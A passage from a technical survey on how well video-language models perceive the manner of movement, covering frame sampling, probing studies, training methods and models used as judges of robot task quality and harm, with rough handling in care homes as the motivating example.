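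They also used a Fourier transform, a standard mathematical method that splits a changing signal into slow and fast fluctuations. One of their measures is the share of the signal's energy in the fast ones:

high-frequency share = energy above a cutoff frequency ÷ total energy

If a steady turn has 5 of 100 units of energy above the cutoff and a jerky one has 30, their shares are 5% and 30%. The share is a rough measure of smoothness, and none of the other benchmarks here has a similar one. However, errors in the estimated positions can also raise the share by making a still hand appear to tremble.

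GPT-4.1 received these numbers along with the frames and wrote detailed captions for about 75,000 videos, following a scheme that includes the intensity of each movement. But the benchmark's score for invented detail compares a model's caption with a reference only on the actions, their order and their direction. A model would not lose points on this score for getting the intensity wrong, such as by calling a violent shove "slight".

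GPT-4.1 also generated the answers to the benchmark's questions, scored some of the results and was one of the models tested. After Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their data, its accuracy on those questions rose from 69.3% to 94.1%. On MotionBench, which has human annotations, its accuracy rose only from 46.2% to 46.6%. The model probably learned more about how GPT-4.1 answers such questions than about how to perceive movement.

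### Judging detail in single body parts

Rough handling may involve only one hand, so a model also has to notice what individual parts of the body are doing. Cao and colleagues tested this by using Gemini-3.1-Flash as a judge. Software had generated movements from written prompts, and the model and human raters judged how realistic each movement looked and how well it matched its prompt. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

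kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The model gave the same judgement as people 80% of the time when the prompt described a single action. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (about 33%, inferred from the published figures), was 0.70. For sequences of actions, agreement was 56% and kappa 0.35. When the prompts specified what individual body parts should do and when, agreement was 40% and kappa only 0.10.

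These figures come from 20, 50 and 20 clips respectively, not from the 1,307 benchmark items. Each level also used different software to generate the movements, so the finer detail may not fully explain the drop. Still, 40% agreement is close to what guessing would give. A model like this could be decent at detecting whether an animated figure had waved, but it is too unreliable for identifying what the other hand was doing.

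## Where information about manner is lost inside a model

A model can lose information about manner at any stage, from the frames it receives to the answer it writes, and each kind of loss needs a different fix. For example, adding frames helps only if the movement happened between the original frames.

### Movements that fall between frames

Suppose a model receives a frame every T seconds and a movement lasts d seconds, where d is less than T. If the movement is equally likely to start at any moment, the probability that a frame shows it is d/T. At most one frame can show it, because the movement ends before the next frame. At one frame per second, a 0.3-second shove appears in a frame 30% of the time.

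Even when a frame catches the shove, the model can't calculate its speed from that one position. The frames on either side show how far the patient moved, but not how quickly. If a shoulder moves 30 cm between two frames a second apart, it may have moved at 30 cm a second the whole time, or at a metre a second for 0.3 seconds. Guaranteeing two frames during a 0.3-second shove takes nearly seven frames a second, and guaranteeing three, the minimum for seeing whether the hand sped up, takes ten.

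A single frame can still contain clues. If the shutter stays open for a fiftieth of a second, a hand moving at a metre a second blurs across 2 cm of the scene, and one moving at 30 cm a second blurs across 6 mm. A braced posture or a sheet left crumpled afterwards may suggest a hard push.

In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) measured how much one frame reveals about a car's speed. They gave six models either one dashcam image or five taken half a second apart. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers, to classify the car as stopped, slow or faster. The probes' F1 scores, averaged over the three classes, were 56 to 62 with one frame and 74 to 82 with five, compared with about 33 for guessing. For every model, a single frame gave more than half of the five-frame improvement over guessing, through blur, the setting and how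 fast cars usually go there. A care home offers fewer such hints, since a bedroom looks much the same whether the carer is gentle or rough.

Denser sampling helps up to a point. *Quantitative Motion Memory* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find, for example, the five seconds in which a person's hands moved fastest, in videos one to three minutes long. The models chose which frames to look at, up to a limit. Raising the limit from 24 frames to 96 increased GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 38% to 82%, but 144 and 192 frames gave 79% and 77%. Missing frames were no longer the main problem at 96 or more, since the model looked at the right stretch in over 90% of searches but still answered wrongly in 13% to 18% of those searches.

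Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, found a similar pattern when models counted repetitions of an exercise. On clips with 20 repetitions, the model Cosmos-Reason2 was off by 14 on average when given one frame per repetition and by 4.6 when given eight. They argue that sampling doesn't explain the failure, because even with eight frames per repetition the error grows from 2.5 at five repetitions to 4.6 at 20. But as a share of the true count, it shrinks from 49% to 23%. Sparse frames may therefore explain more of the failure than Khoshnoodi and Bargal suggest, though the 23% error with eight frames per repetition must have some other cause.

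### Looking for the signal inside the model

To find that other cause, researchers can train a separate probe at each stage of a model and test each probe on clips that weren't used to train it. Most of these probes are linear, meaning they only add up weighted numbers and can do little computation of their own.

In *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained probes on videos of a single shape moving left, right, up or down. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes probes for whether a clip runs forwards or backwards. Kim and colleagues probed for speed in two small models that differed in their encoder. One used SigLIP, which processes each frame separately, and the other used V-JEPA, which learned from video by predicting hidden parts of clips.

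| Study | What the probe looked for | Chance | After the encoder | After the connector | Late in the language model | The model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Direction of a shape | 25% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, V-JEPA | Which copy is faster | 33% | 86.7% | 83.5% | 46.9% | 33.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, SigLIP | Which copy is faster | 33% | 36.4% | under 40% | 34.7% | not given |
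| *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* | Forwards or backwards | 50% | 73.1% | not given | 53.0% | not given |

The first row is the clearest case of information that a model represents but doesn't report. LLaVA-Video-7B still represents the direction almost fully when it writes its answer, yet the answer is close to a guess. The model also failed when it could answer in its own words, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the failure. Some other models did better on the same videos, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 69.5%.

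In the V-JEPA model, information about speed passes through the connector but weakens inside the language model. The full model gave the same answer to a clip and a re-timed copy 89% of the time. In the SigLIP model, the probes found almost no information about speed to begin with.

With SigLIP, a later stage can still detect some movement by comparing frames. On the easier task of telling a clip from a half-speed version, a probe given each frame's position in the sequence was right 73.5% of the time with SigLIP, where chance is 50%. LLaVA-Video-7B also uses a SigLIP encoder, and the direction in which a lone shape moved was easy to read in that model, since it can be found by comparing the shape's position in successive frames.

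*Tracing the Arrow of Time* reports a starker contrast between encoders. On reversed clips, probes scored about 50% with three encoders that work mainly frame by frame, and 81% to 89% with three built for video. But the probe takes a weighted average over all the pieces of a clip, and by its formula their order makes no difference. If an encoder handles each frame alone, as DINOv2 does, the probe gets the same pieces from a clip and its reversal, so it could only score 50%. The stronger evidence is that two Qwen models stayed at chance after training on reversed clips, even though their language parts do receive the order of the frames.

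The connector can discard information that the encoder kept. One video encoder in that study turns a clip into 16 time steps, each a grid of 16 by 16 patches, which makes 4,096 pieces that the connector had to reduce to 256. A model trained on reversed clips got 92.0% right when the connector kept all 16 time steps and shrank each grid to 4 by 4, but only 78.8% when it merged the time steps into four and kept an 8-by-8 grid. With a Q-Former, a common connector that uses a fixed set of learned queries to select what to pass on, the model scored near chance.

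Training an encoder to match captions can also make direction harder for a probe to read. The probe scored 81.1% on one version of the encoder InternVideo2 and 49.5% on a later version that had also learned to match video with text. It could still read direction from the later version's middle layers, but not from its last layers. Yet language models that learned from reversed clips, with this later version frozen as their encoder, got 79% and 83% right. A chance-level probe score therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone. Likewise, for the forwards-or-backwards row in the table, direction may persist late in the language model in a form that a linear probe can't read.

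Both kinds of failure can occur in one model. In three of the models that Winter and colleagues tested, the last layer contained information about the camera car's speed that the models' answers didn't fully reflect. Probes on that layer estimated the speed with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, while the models' own answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. Always answering 20.2 km/h would have been off by 10.5 km/h.

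However, the probes scored only 29 to 50 across the six models on the three-way test of another vehicle's speed, where a green box marked the vehicle. Sometimes they scored lower than the models' answers. Marking the vehicle in every frame made no real difference to the answers, so the models probably weren't losing track of it. They seem to hardly represent its speed. Judging a carer is more like judging the other vehicle, although a fixed camera should make the carer easier to judge.

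### What a successful probe proves

Khoshnoodi and Bargal applied their probe to the final numbers from which the model produces its first word. The step that turns those numbers into a word is itself close to linear, so the probe had no more power than the model's own output step. On real exercise clips, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were off by 7.9 repetitions on average, while the probe was off by 3.1. Always answering ten would have been off by 5.0. The model's answers clustered on a few numbers whatever the clip showed.

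However, a probe may rely on something correlated with the count, such as clip length, since longer clips tend to contain more repetitions. The researchers therefore also made artificial four-second clips in which, for example, a disc flashes a set number of times. On these clips, the probe came within one of the correct number more than 90% of the time, even for 14 to 20 flashes.

That result is suspiciously good, because the models received 16 frames per clip, too few for anyone to count 20 flashes by looking. The probe must have learned some pattern that the sampling produces for each count. The model still didn't use this information, but the probe's success isn't evidence that the model had followed the repetitions.

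Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give better evidence of what information it uses. *Causality Matters* (2025) reports experiments that blocked links between parts of a model and measured how far its confidence in the right answer fell. Blocking links between frames in the early layers lowered this confidence, as did blocking links from the frames to the question's words in later layers. The final answer drew mainly on the question's words and hardly at all directly on the frames. The model therefore has to form information about timing by linking frames, then pass it to the question's words, and either step can fail.

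Lee and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B to name the direction of simple shapes. The model did worse with cut-out photographs of objects on real backgrounds, where its internal signal for each direction kept the same pattern but was weaker. Restoring the signal's strength raised accuracy by up to 15.5 points, which shows that the model's answers depend on it. The method isn't a working repair, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide which signal to boost.

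None of these probes looked for gentleness or force, which a model could miss even if it represented speed and direction.

### Captions that leave out the manner

If the information often reaches the language model, the most likely reason the model ignores it is its training text. A model learns to use whatever helps it predict the captions and answers it trains on, and few of those depend on movement. Lee and colleagues estimated that at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video-178K, a large training set for video-language models, depend on the direction of movement. The share that depends on manner could be higher or lower, though captions can usually be true without an adverb.

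Models can often get the verb right from objects and settings. Hendricks and Nematzadeh found that image-language models tend to understand verbs through the objects that usually appear with them, according to *InstrAction* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Later researchers found the same reliance on static cues in video models that received several frames. Such a model can learn to associate a pan and an egg with "frying" without using any information about motion.

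Yang and colleagues tried to correct this with contrast captions. They had a language model write false versions of the narration from cooking videos, either changing the verb but keeping the objects, or swapping the order of two steps but keeping the words. In one of their tests, a model has to pick the true caption from ten that all mention the same objects. To prevent their own model from relying on the style of the false captions, they trained it on swapped orders when testing verbs and on changed verbs when testing order.

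Even this attempt to make models more sensitive to actions removes information about manner. The software reduces each caption to short verb phrases, so an instruction to crack an egg on the side of a ceramic mug becomes "crack egg". The contrast captions never change an adverb, either. A model could learn to distinguish perfectly between whisking and cracking without being trained to detect whether someone whisked gently.

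Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, tested how well a model can learn verbs from still images alone. The model started with no knowledge of language. Each training example combined an image from before an action, a sentence describing the action and an image from after it. The basic task was to predict the sentence from the two images. Some versions of the model also had to predict one image from the other image and the sentence, which should help most with verbs that name a result.

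The table shows how these extra tasks changed the learning of 34 manner verbs and 54 result verbs, compared with the basic task alone. The time to learn a verb is given in training steps, converted from the published logarithms. Surprisal measures, in bits, how improbable the correct verb is under the model, so a fall of one bit means the verb's probability has doubled.

| Extra task | Time to learn, manner verbs | Time to learn, result verbs | Final surprisal, manner verbs | Final surprisal, result verbs |
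|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the earlier image | +2% | −29% | −0.46 | −0.43 |
| Predict the later image | +5% | −19% | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Both | −5% | −28% | −0.58 | −0.63 |

With the extra tasks, the model learned result verbs considerably faster, but manner verbs took about as long as before. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the still images, which show results better than manner. The final surprisal is much weaker evidence for this explanation, because both kinds of verb improved by nearly the same amount. On a smaller test with real videos, however, result verbs improved by 0.28 bits and manner verbs by 0.15.

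The model improved on manner verbs even though it never received any movement, so whatever it learned about "pet" in "pet dog" came from the objects, the poses and the other words. Training on shuffled descriptions, which broke the link between each action and its images, made models less sensitive to the outcome shown, about equally for both kinds of verb. Still images therefore contain evidence about many manner verbs, and a model trained on video can use that same evidence without needing the motion.

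### Training models to use movement

If training text is the problem, adding questions that can be answered only by observing movement should help. Kim and colleagues tested this with their re-timed and reversed clips, which made up about 6% of the training examples. With the V-JEPA encoder, accuracy at comparing speeds rose from 33.7% to 92.8% partway through training and finished at 98.7%. With SigLIP, accuracy was 34.8% at the same point and finished at 55.7%.

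This comparison distinguishes the two kinds of failure better than any probe alone. Both models received the same training, so the difference must come from their encoders' output. The V-JEPA model already represented speed but didn't report it, and training quickly fixed that. The SigLIP model had to learn to work out speed by comparing frames, and it only partly succeeded.

Winter and colleagues got a similar result by training Qwen3-VL-8B on driving footage. Its score for the camera car's speed rose from 40.9 to 90.1, and it still reached 89.0 when they left the visual encoder unchanged, so the encoder must already have been supplying that information. For the other vehicle, the model's score rose from 30.5 to 71.0 and the probe's from 41.1 to 69.9, so training had to build the representation as well as improve the answers.

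But the trained model may have learned a shortcut for speed. When the researchers shuffled the earlier frames, its score for the camera car fell only from 89.5 to 86.4. It was probably relying on how much the frames differed, which indicates speed even when they are out of order. That difference wouldn't show whether a movement was smooth or jerky.

Training on text alone can partly improve how a model connects movement with words. Bagad and Zisserman's training on contrasting sentences, which improved adverb recognition without any new video, also helped the model distinguish opposite actions such as opening and closing. When the model had to rank clips of an action above clips of its opposite, where chance is 50, its score rose from 77.7 to 88.9 on one set of videos and from 60.5 to 71.4 on the hardest set. As with the adverbs, this suggests that the unchanged encoder was already providing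 information that the language model hadn't used.

Adding motion features gives less consistent results. Lee and colleagues tested five models designed specially for motion, and they averaged only 22% to 38% on the direction videos, where chance is 25%. The researchers then tried their own method, DeltaDirect, on LLaVA-Video-7B. During training, it subtracts the connector's output for each frame from its output for the next, averages the differences across the picture, and uses the result to predict an arrow:

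arrow = change in the object's position ÷ distance moved

If an object moves 3 cm right and 4 cm up, it has travelled 5 cm, and its direction, written as an arrow of length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary training on questions about direction raised average accuracy from 25.9% to 79.3%, and DeltaDirect raised it to 85.9%. On real videos, where chance is about 40%, accuracy was 43.1% before training, 58.6% after ordinary training and 64.5% with DeltaDirect.

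Dividing by the distance deliberately removes speed so that the model learns only direction. A slow push and a violent shove to the right therefore produce the same arrow. A version meant to teach manner would have to keep the distance and the time between frames, but these results don't show how well that would work.

### Giving the model measurements

Jung and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring movement outside the model. Separate software estimates the 3D position of a person's joints in every frame. The model then decides what to measure and calls tools that do the calculation. For instance, hand speed is the speed of the wrist relative to the midpoint of the shoulders, divided by shoulder width. If a person's shoulders are 40 cm apart, a wrist moving at one metre per second scores 2.5.

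Seven models found the right five-second stretch in 2% to 40% of searches without the tools and in 95% to 98% with them. A small open model using the tools did as well as GPT-6.1 Sol. The tools also raised models' accuracy in comparing clips that differed only slightly, from between 49% and 82% to about 95%. When the differences were easier to see, the tools didn't improve GPT-6.1 Sol's results. It agreed with 94% to 95% of one set of human judgments without them and 94% with them.

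When Qwen3.8-27B received only the joint positions and wrote its own code, its accuracy rose from 12% to 62% at finding the right stretch but fell from 92% to 80% at comparing clips. Such programs sometimes measured the wrong thing, such as hand speed without subtracting whole-body movement. With written definitions of each quantity, the model reached 91% on both tasks, and with the finished tools it reached 97% and 98%.

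These gains show that a language model can reason well about movement once it has reliable numbers, but not that its own vision has improved. The numbers cover only hand and foot speed, hand height, stance width and knee bend, and each test video showed only one person. In a care home, the software would have to track two bodies in contact, each partly hiding the other, and the joint positions still wouldn't show how hard the carer pushed.

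## Models as judges of how well a robot did its task

Robot researchers usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot reached its goal. This ignores how the robot got there. If a robot drops a cup twice and knocks over a glass before putting the cup on a shelf, the attempt still counts as a success. Telling it apart from a clean attempt means watching the recordings, which takes people a long time, so researchers have started giving the job to video-language models. The models have to notice drops, collisions and damage in ordinary footage. This resembles noticing rough handling more closely than comparing the speeds of two clips does.

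Models with similar success rates can differ widely in how well they do a task. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 908 successful runs in which one of three vision-language-action models controlled a simulated robot, and engineers graded the quality of each run. For picking up an object, a high grade required a direct approach with no hesitation or drops, while long delays, several drops or repeated failed attempts meant a low grade. Over all four tasks, the engineers graded 44% of the successes high and 34% low. Two of the models, π0 and SpatialVLA, had fairly similar success rates at picking things up, 32% and 38%, but 52% of π0's successes were low quality, compared with 15% of SpatialVLA's.

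Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, changed conditions such as the lighting and camera angle in simulated tasks. In some cases, two models still succeeded about equally often, but the movements in their successful runs differed substantially. In one successful run with a changed camera angle, the robot dropped a bowl and picked it up again. The researchers found these differences from the robot's recorded positions, without using a model to watch the video.

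### Scoring a run from 0 to 5

*RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far of video-language models as judges of real robots. The test uses 2,301 recordings of 15 types of robot, gathered from 23 sources. The robots completed the task in 58% of the recordings, but 38.9% of these successes involved a harmful event, a retry or both.

A harmful event is minor if it has no lasting effect, such as a bump or a dropped object that stays intact and within the robot's reach. Severe events include damage, a large spill, an object lost out of reach, a robot stuck after a collision, and contact that the robot initiates with a person. A retry is a distinct new attempt at a step, so small corrections within one continuous movement don't count.

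Each run gets a score from 0 to 5:

score = starting points − harm − retries − unrecoverable end

A run starts with 5 points if the robot completed the task, and otherwise with 4 times the fraction of steps it achieved. It loses 0.5 points if its worst harmful event was minor and 2 if that event was severe. It also loses 0.5 for one or two retries, or 1 for three or more. An unfinished run loses another point if the robot could no longer complete the task without human help. Any run that completes the task or achieves at least one step scores at least 1.

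Suppose a robot has to place three rings. It drops the third ring on the table, picks it up again and finishes the job. The drop is minor harm and the second grasp is a retry, so the score is 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.

In another run, the third ring rolls off the table and out of reach. The robot has picked up three rings and placed two, completing five of the six steps, so it starts with 4 × 5/6 = 3.33 points. It loses 2 for severe harm and 1 for ending in an unrecoverable state. That leaves 0.33, so it gets the minimum score of 1. If the ring had stayed within reach, the score would have been 3.33 − 0.5 = 2.83.

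Because of the minimum, damage may not lower the score of a run that fails early. A robot that achieves one of four steps scores 4 × 1/4 = 1 whether or not it breaks something. Completing the task can also outweigh doing damage. A robot that breaks a plate but finishes the task without a retry scores 3, while one that achieves 70% of the steps harmlessly scores 2.8. These trade-offs may be reasonable for sorting blocks, but they would be hard to defend in a hospital. Navasardyan and colleagues recommend that safety-critical users adjust the deductions and validate them again.

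The score matches people's preferences fairly well. Two people who hadn't helped set the deductions each compared 200 pairs of runs, and their choices matched the scores about 80% of the time. They agreed with each other 88% of the time. They sometimes preferred the faster run, but the score doesn't account for speed unless the slower run also had more retries.

Existing reward models, which score a robot's behaviour for use in training, seem to track completion much better than quality. One person ranked 10 to 15 runs of each of three tasks, and the researchers measured how well several scores correlated with this ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The reward model Robometer-4B reached 0.73 over all runs but only 0.22 among the successful ones. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also reached 0.22 among the successful runs. The RoboGrade score reached 0.86 over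 all runs and 0.50 among the successful ones, where counting retries alone reached 0.78. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people notice repeated attempts more than anything else when the robot succeeds.

### Models recognise completion better than harm

Navasardyan and colleagues then tested 11 models as judges. Each model received the instruction, a checklist of steps and all the camera views. It then reported whether the robot had finished, which harmful events and retries had occurred, and when. The table gives results for five of the models. The first three columns show balanced accuracy, and the last shows the share of runs for which the model's answers produced exactly the right score.

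| Model | Completion | Worst harm | Retries | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.7% | 57.1% | 58.4% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 54.7% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.2% | 51.9% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 76.9% | 46.5% | 44.4% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51.1% | 34.2% | 31.0% | 32.5% |

Random guessing would score 50% on completion and 33% on harm, which has three levels (none, minor and severe). Gemma 4 12B scores close to that on both, while Claude Opus 5.5 is good at judging completion and mediocre at judging harm.

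Claude's 57.1% for harm is an average of very different results. It was right about more than 93% of the harmless runs but only 34.1% (45 of 132) of the runs with severe harm, which matter most. The average implies roughly 44% for minor harm.

The 34.1% may understate how often Claude noticed that something had gone badly wrong. An event counted only if the model placed it within three seconds of the reference time, or within one frame interval if that was longer. A model that correctly reported a broken object but gave the wrong time was marked wrong. A monitor that only had to raise an alarm might do better.

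The judges also had less evidence than GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that drafted the answer key. Claude received 32 frames from each camera, and Gemini received one frame a second, so both could miss brief events between frames. GPT-6.1 Sol requested extra frames for 60% of the runs and close-ups for 30%, an option the judges didn't have. Giving them that option might improve their scores, but nobody has tested this on RoboGrade.

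Results for severe harm also vary by source. Of the 132 severe cases, 48 come from ARMBench, whose labels cover handling defects such as packages that come open. Claude got 9 of these right (19%), compared with 36 of the 84 from other sources (43%). Qwen3.8-27B got one of the ARMBench cases right, but it beat Claude on another source, RoboVAD, by 16 to 12 out of 24. The best judge overall may therefore not be the best one for a particular robot.

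Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. The five judges with the smallest average error in their scores all got the same 63 severe cases wrong. A vote among these judges was less accurate on harm than Claude alone, but it did help in deciding whether a failed run was recoverable, raising balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 72.9%.

Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. People reviewed GPT-6.1 Sol's labels for about half of the runs: 756 with warning signs, such as a label the model had marked as uncertain, and 400 others chosen at random. They changed at least one label in 10% of the random sample. If the same rate holds for the 1,145 runs that nobody checked, about 115 of those have at least one wrong label. The reviewers also saw the model's labels before deciding, so they may have accepted some that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The researchers left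 OpenAI's models out of the comparison because those might tend to label runs the way GPT-6.1 Sol does.

*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with different models, found a similar weakness. It tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges of 1,032 simulated clips, half of them failures. The clips and their quality grades come from the study of 908 successes, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence about what counts as a good run. F1 scores for judging completion ranged from 0.39 to 0.84, depending on the model and the task. When grading quality as high, medium or low, the models were right between 19% and 48% of the time, while random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

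The models often missed hesitation, vibration, an unstable grip, a slight collision or a brief loss of control. Sometimes they judged the final state and overlooked what happened in the middle. They also gave credit to robots that almost finished or picked up the wrong object, such as a can of Coca-Cola instead of Pepsi. In a pilot test, four open models rated every run successful, much like the models that accepted both the true and the false caption about manner.

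These models were rarely uncertain, so their confidence would be little help to a developer deciding which grades a person should check. On average, they gave their chosen quality grade a probability of at least 93%, even though most of the grades were wrong. Their uncertainty was only weakly related to the size of their errors, with correlations between about 0 and 0.31. Both models are now old, and Navasardyan and colleagues didn't report whether newer judges are less confident when they are likely to be wrong.

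### Comparing two runs

Models seem to do much better when they only have to choose the better of two runs. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models this way in *R2S-Eval*. Each model first described both videos, covering smoothness, continuity, completion and visible signs of force, then compared the descriptions to choose the better run. Three people judged 200 pairs from each of two sets of simulated tasks by the same criteria. The models agreed with the majority of the three on 78% to 87% of pairs from LIBERO, a standard collection of tasks, and on 88.5% to 93% of pairs from a set that simulated the researchers' own robot.

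These figures don't necessarily mean that the models perceived manner. Each set had 67 pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed, 67 in which both failed, and 66 in which both succeeded. If people always preferred the run that got further, a judge that knew only how far each robot got could be right on all 134 pairs with a failure. Guessing on the other 66 would add about 33, for 167 out of 200, or 83.5%. The models averaged 82.9% on LIBERO, so they could have achieved that without noticing how the successful robots moved.

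The second set is better evidence. A model that agreed with people on 93% of the 200 pairs got 186 right. Only 134 of the pairs were not success pairs, so it must have got at least 52 of the 66 success pairs right, or 79%. The weakest model must have got at least 43 right, or 65%. The models therefore detected some differences between successful runs. They may mostly have detected retries, though, since the researchers' example of a better success is a robot that grasps the object at the first attempt. Wang and colleagues don't give separate results for smoothness or force.

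As with ranked captions, a judge can overrate two runs and still rank them correctly, which is enough for choosing between two robots. But a safety monitor has only one recording and must determine whether the robot did something harmful in it.

### Training a judge on expert scores

Training can also make a big difference. For *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 recordings of real robots, some steered by people and others controlled by AI models. For about 6,000 of these, ten experts scored each run from 1 to 10 based on completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. The experts agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 between each expert's scores and those of the others.

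Before training, the scores of InternVL3.5-4B, a small general model, had a correlation of only 0.01 with the experts' scores. A second small model didn't produce usable answers. After training on the expert scores, InternVL3.5-4B reached 0.80, and the researchers' own judge, AutoEval-S, reached 0.81. AutoEval-S still reached 0.71 on tasks and robot arms that were not in its training data. The untrained models had only four billion parameters, so their failure is weak evidence of how a model like Claude Opus 5.5 would do.

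The correlation of 0.81 may overstate how much the trained judges learned about manner. Over a third of the runs were failures, and scoring runs only by whether they succeeded would give a correlation of 0.53 with the experts. The judge could also tell with 99% accuracy whether a person or an AI model had controlled the robot. If people generally steered more smoothly, part of the judge's agreement with the experts could have come from recognising who was in control. A separate correlation for successful runs by AI models would help to settle this, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

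The researchers did test whether adding data about the robot's joints improved on video alone. The software reduced each run to three numbers: how much the speed varied in the least steady joint, how much the acceleration varied in the least steady joint, and the average speed. The researchers compared the results with a second set of quality labels, which combined physical measurements with expert rankings. The correlation with these labels was 0.54 for joint data alone, 0.81 for video alone, and 0.84 for both together.

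The gain from adding joint data is small, even though the labels were partly based on smoothness measurements. Three numbers may be too crude a summary of a whole run, since a jerk lasting a fraction of a second could barely change a figure calculated over the full recording. The experts also worked from the video, so a hard grip with no visible effect couldn't have influenced their scores.

Valle and colleagues got more out of simple measurements of the robot's path. One of them tracks how much the gripper's velocity changes from moment to moment:

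change in velocity = current position − 2 × previous position + the position before that

If a gripper moves steadily through 0, 2, 4 and 6 cm, the change in distance moved from one step to the next is zero throughout. If it moves in bursts through 0, 4, 4 and 8 cm, the changes are −4 and 4 cm. For picking up objects, unsteadier movement went with lower quality grades, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.70 for the three robot models. The correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.42 for moving one object near another, a task that also depended on the object's final orientation, which a measure of the gripper's movement doesn't capture.

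### Using judges to improve robots

A robot can learn from a judge's scores, so what the judge misses could affect how the robot behaves. The least direct use of the scores is to select which recordings a robot learns to imitate. Navasardyan and colleagues tried this in simulation with 1,926 runs of a robot putting objects in a basket. They trained one group of robots on randomly chosen runs, another on successful runs only, and a third on the runs with the highest scores. At each training set size, the three sets had the same number of frames.

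| Frames in the training set | Harm rate, random runs | Harm rate, successes only | Harm rate, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 47.2% | 40.1% | 31.9% |
| 24,000 | 39.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| 47,000 | 30.7% | 32.5% | 30.4% |

With the smallest training set, choosing examples by score instead of success cut the harm rate (the share of test runs with at least one harmful event) from 40.1% to 31.9% and raised the success rate from 91.4% to 95.9%. More than half of the runs in the successes-only sets contained harm or a retry, so those robots were learning from flawed examples. With the largest training set, random selection did about as well as choosing by score, perhaps because the robots benefited from more varied examples. Even the best robots caused harm in three out of ten runs.

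This experiment did not use a video-language model. The simulator calculated the scores from contact forces and the exact positions of objects, so it could detect collisions that a camera might miss. The result shows that accurate scores can reduce harm, but not that scores from a judge that misses most severe harm would do the same. If a judge detected only a third of severe cases and scored the rest as harmless, the average deduction for severe harm would fall from 2 points to about 0.67, little more than the 0.5 deducted for a single retry.

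A judge can also guide a robot while it works. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the robot generates several possible movements, and a video generator predicts what the scene would look like after each one. A trained critic compares the predicted final frames two at a time and picks the one closest to success. This raised the average success rate on real tasks by 11%.

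The critic needed special training because small errors matter in this kind of work, where a gripper can miss an object by a millimetre. On pairs of frames from eight simulated tasks, the trained critic chose correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for Gemini 3 without further training and 50% for chance. When the critic was trained only on successful runs, rather than on both successes and failures, its accuracy at telling a success from a failure was 26% lower.

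The critic judges progress rather than manner. It receives one still picture from the end of each predicted movement, so it has no basis for ranking a gentle push above a violent one if both would leave the object in the same place. It could still steer a robot away from a push that visibly knocks something over.

The same problem affects judges that report only success. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open model to estimate the probability that a robot completed its task from ten frames recorded by the main camera. The model's balanced accuracy was 95.2% on a type of robot included in its training data and 78.2% on robots and laboratories that were not. Judging a thousand runs costs about 19 cents in computing time, so the model could supply rewards cheaply. But a robot that learned from these rewards alone would gain from being careful only where carelessness would make it fail.

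### Force, speed and contact with people

Even a perfect RoboGrade judge would miss a lot of rough handling, because the score counts harmful events and retries. A robot that squeezes a cup much harder than necessary loses no points if the cup doesn't break, slip or spill. Speed and smoothness don't affect the score either, so a robot can swing its arm fast past someone's face and still get 5 out of 5.

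The rules also don't fit tasks that involve touching people. Any contact the robot initiates with a person counts as severe harm, however light. That is sensible for a robot that sorts packages, but a care robot has to touch its patients. If it turned a patient successfully at the first attempt, it would score 5 − 2 = 3 whether it was gentle or rough. Without the rule, a gentle turn and a rough one would both score 5, unless the rough one caused visible harm. To separate them, the score would need a scale for how hard the robot pushes or grips.

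Some of the other judges do consider force, but only through its visible effects. Wang and colleagues told their models to look for signs such as wobbling, slipping and squeezing, and not to guess numerical values for force. Liu and colleagues warn that their collision criterion doesn't fully certify safety, and suggest adding force and touch sensors.

A safety monitor that used the best of these judges would also raise false alarms. On RoboGrade, Claude correctly labelled 45 runs with severe harm but may have mislabelled up to about 107 of the roughly 1,540 harmless ones. About one run in 17 involved severe harm. In a workplace where severe harm is much rarer, the ratio of false alarms to correct ones would be much higher, and the monitor might still miss most serious incidents.

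Developers can avoid some of these problems by using the robot's own data. A robot already records the positions of its joints, which are enough to calculate speed and jerkiness. Force sensors in its hands could also detect a hard squeeze that leaves no visible trace. A video judge would still be useful for identifying what happened to the objects and people around the robot, such as a spill or a fall.

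## Robots told to act gently or slowly

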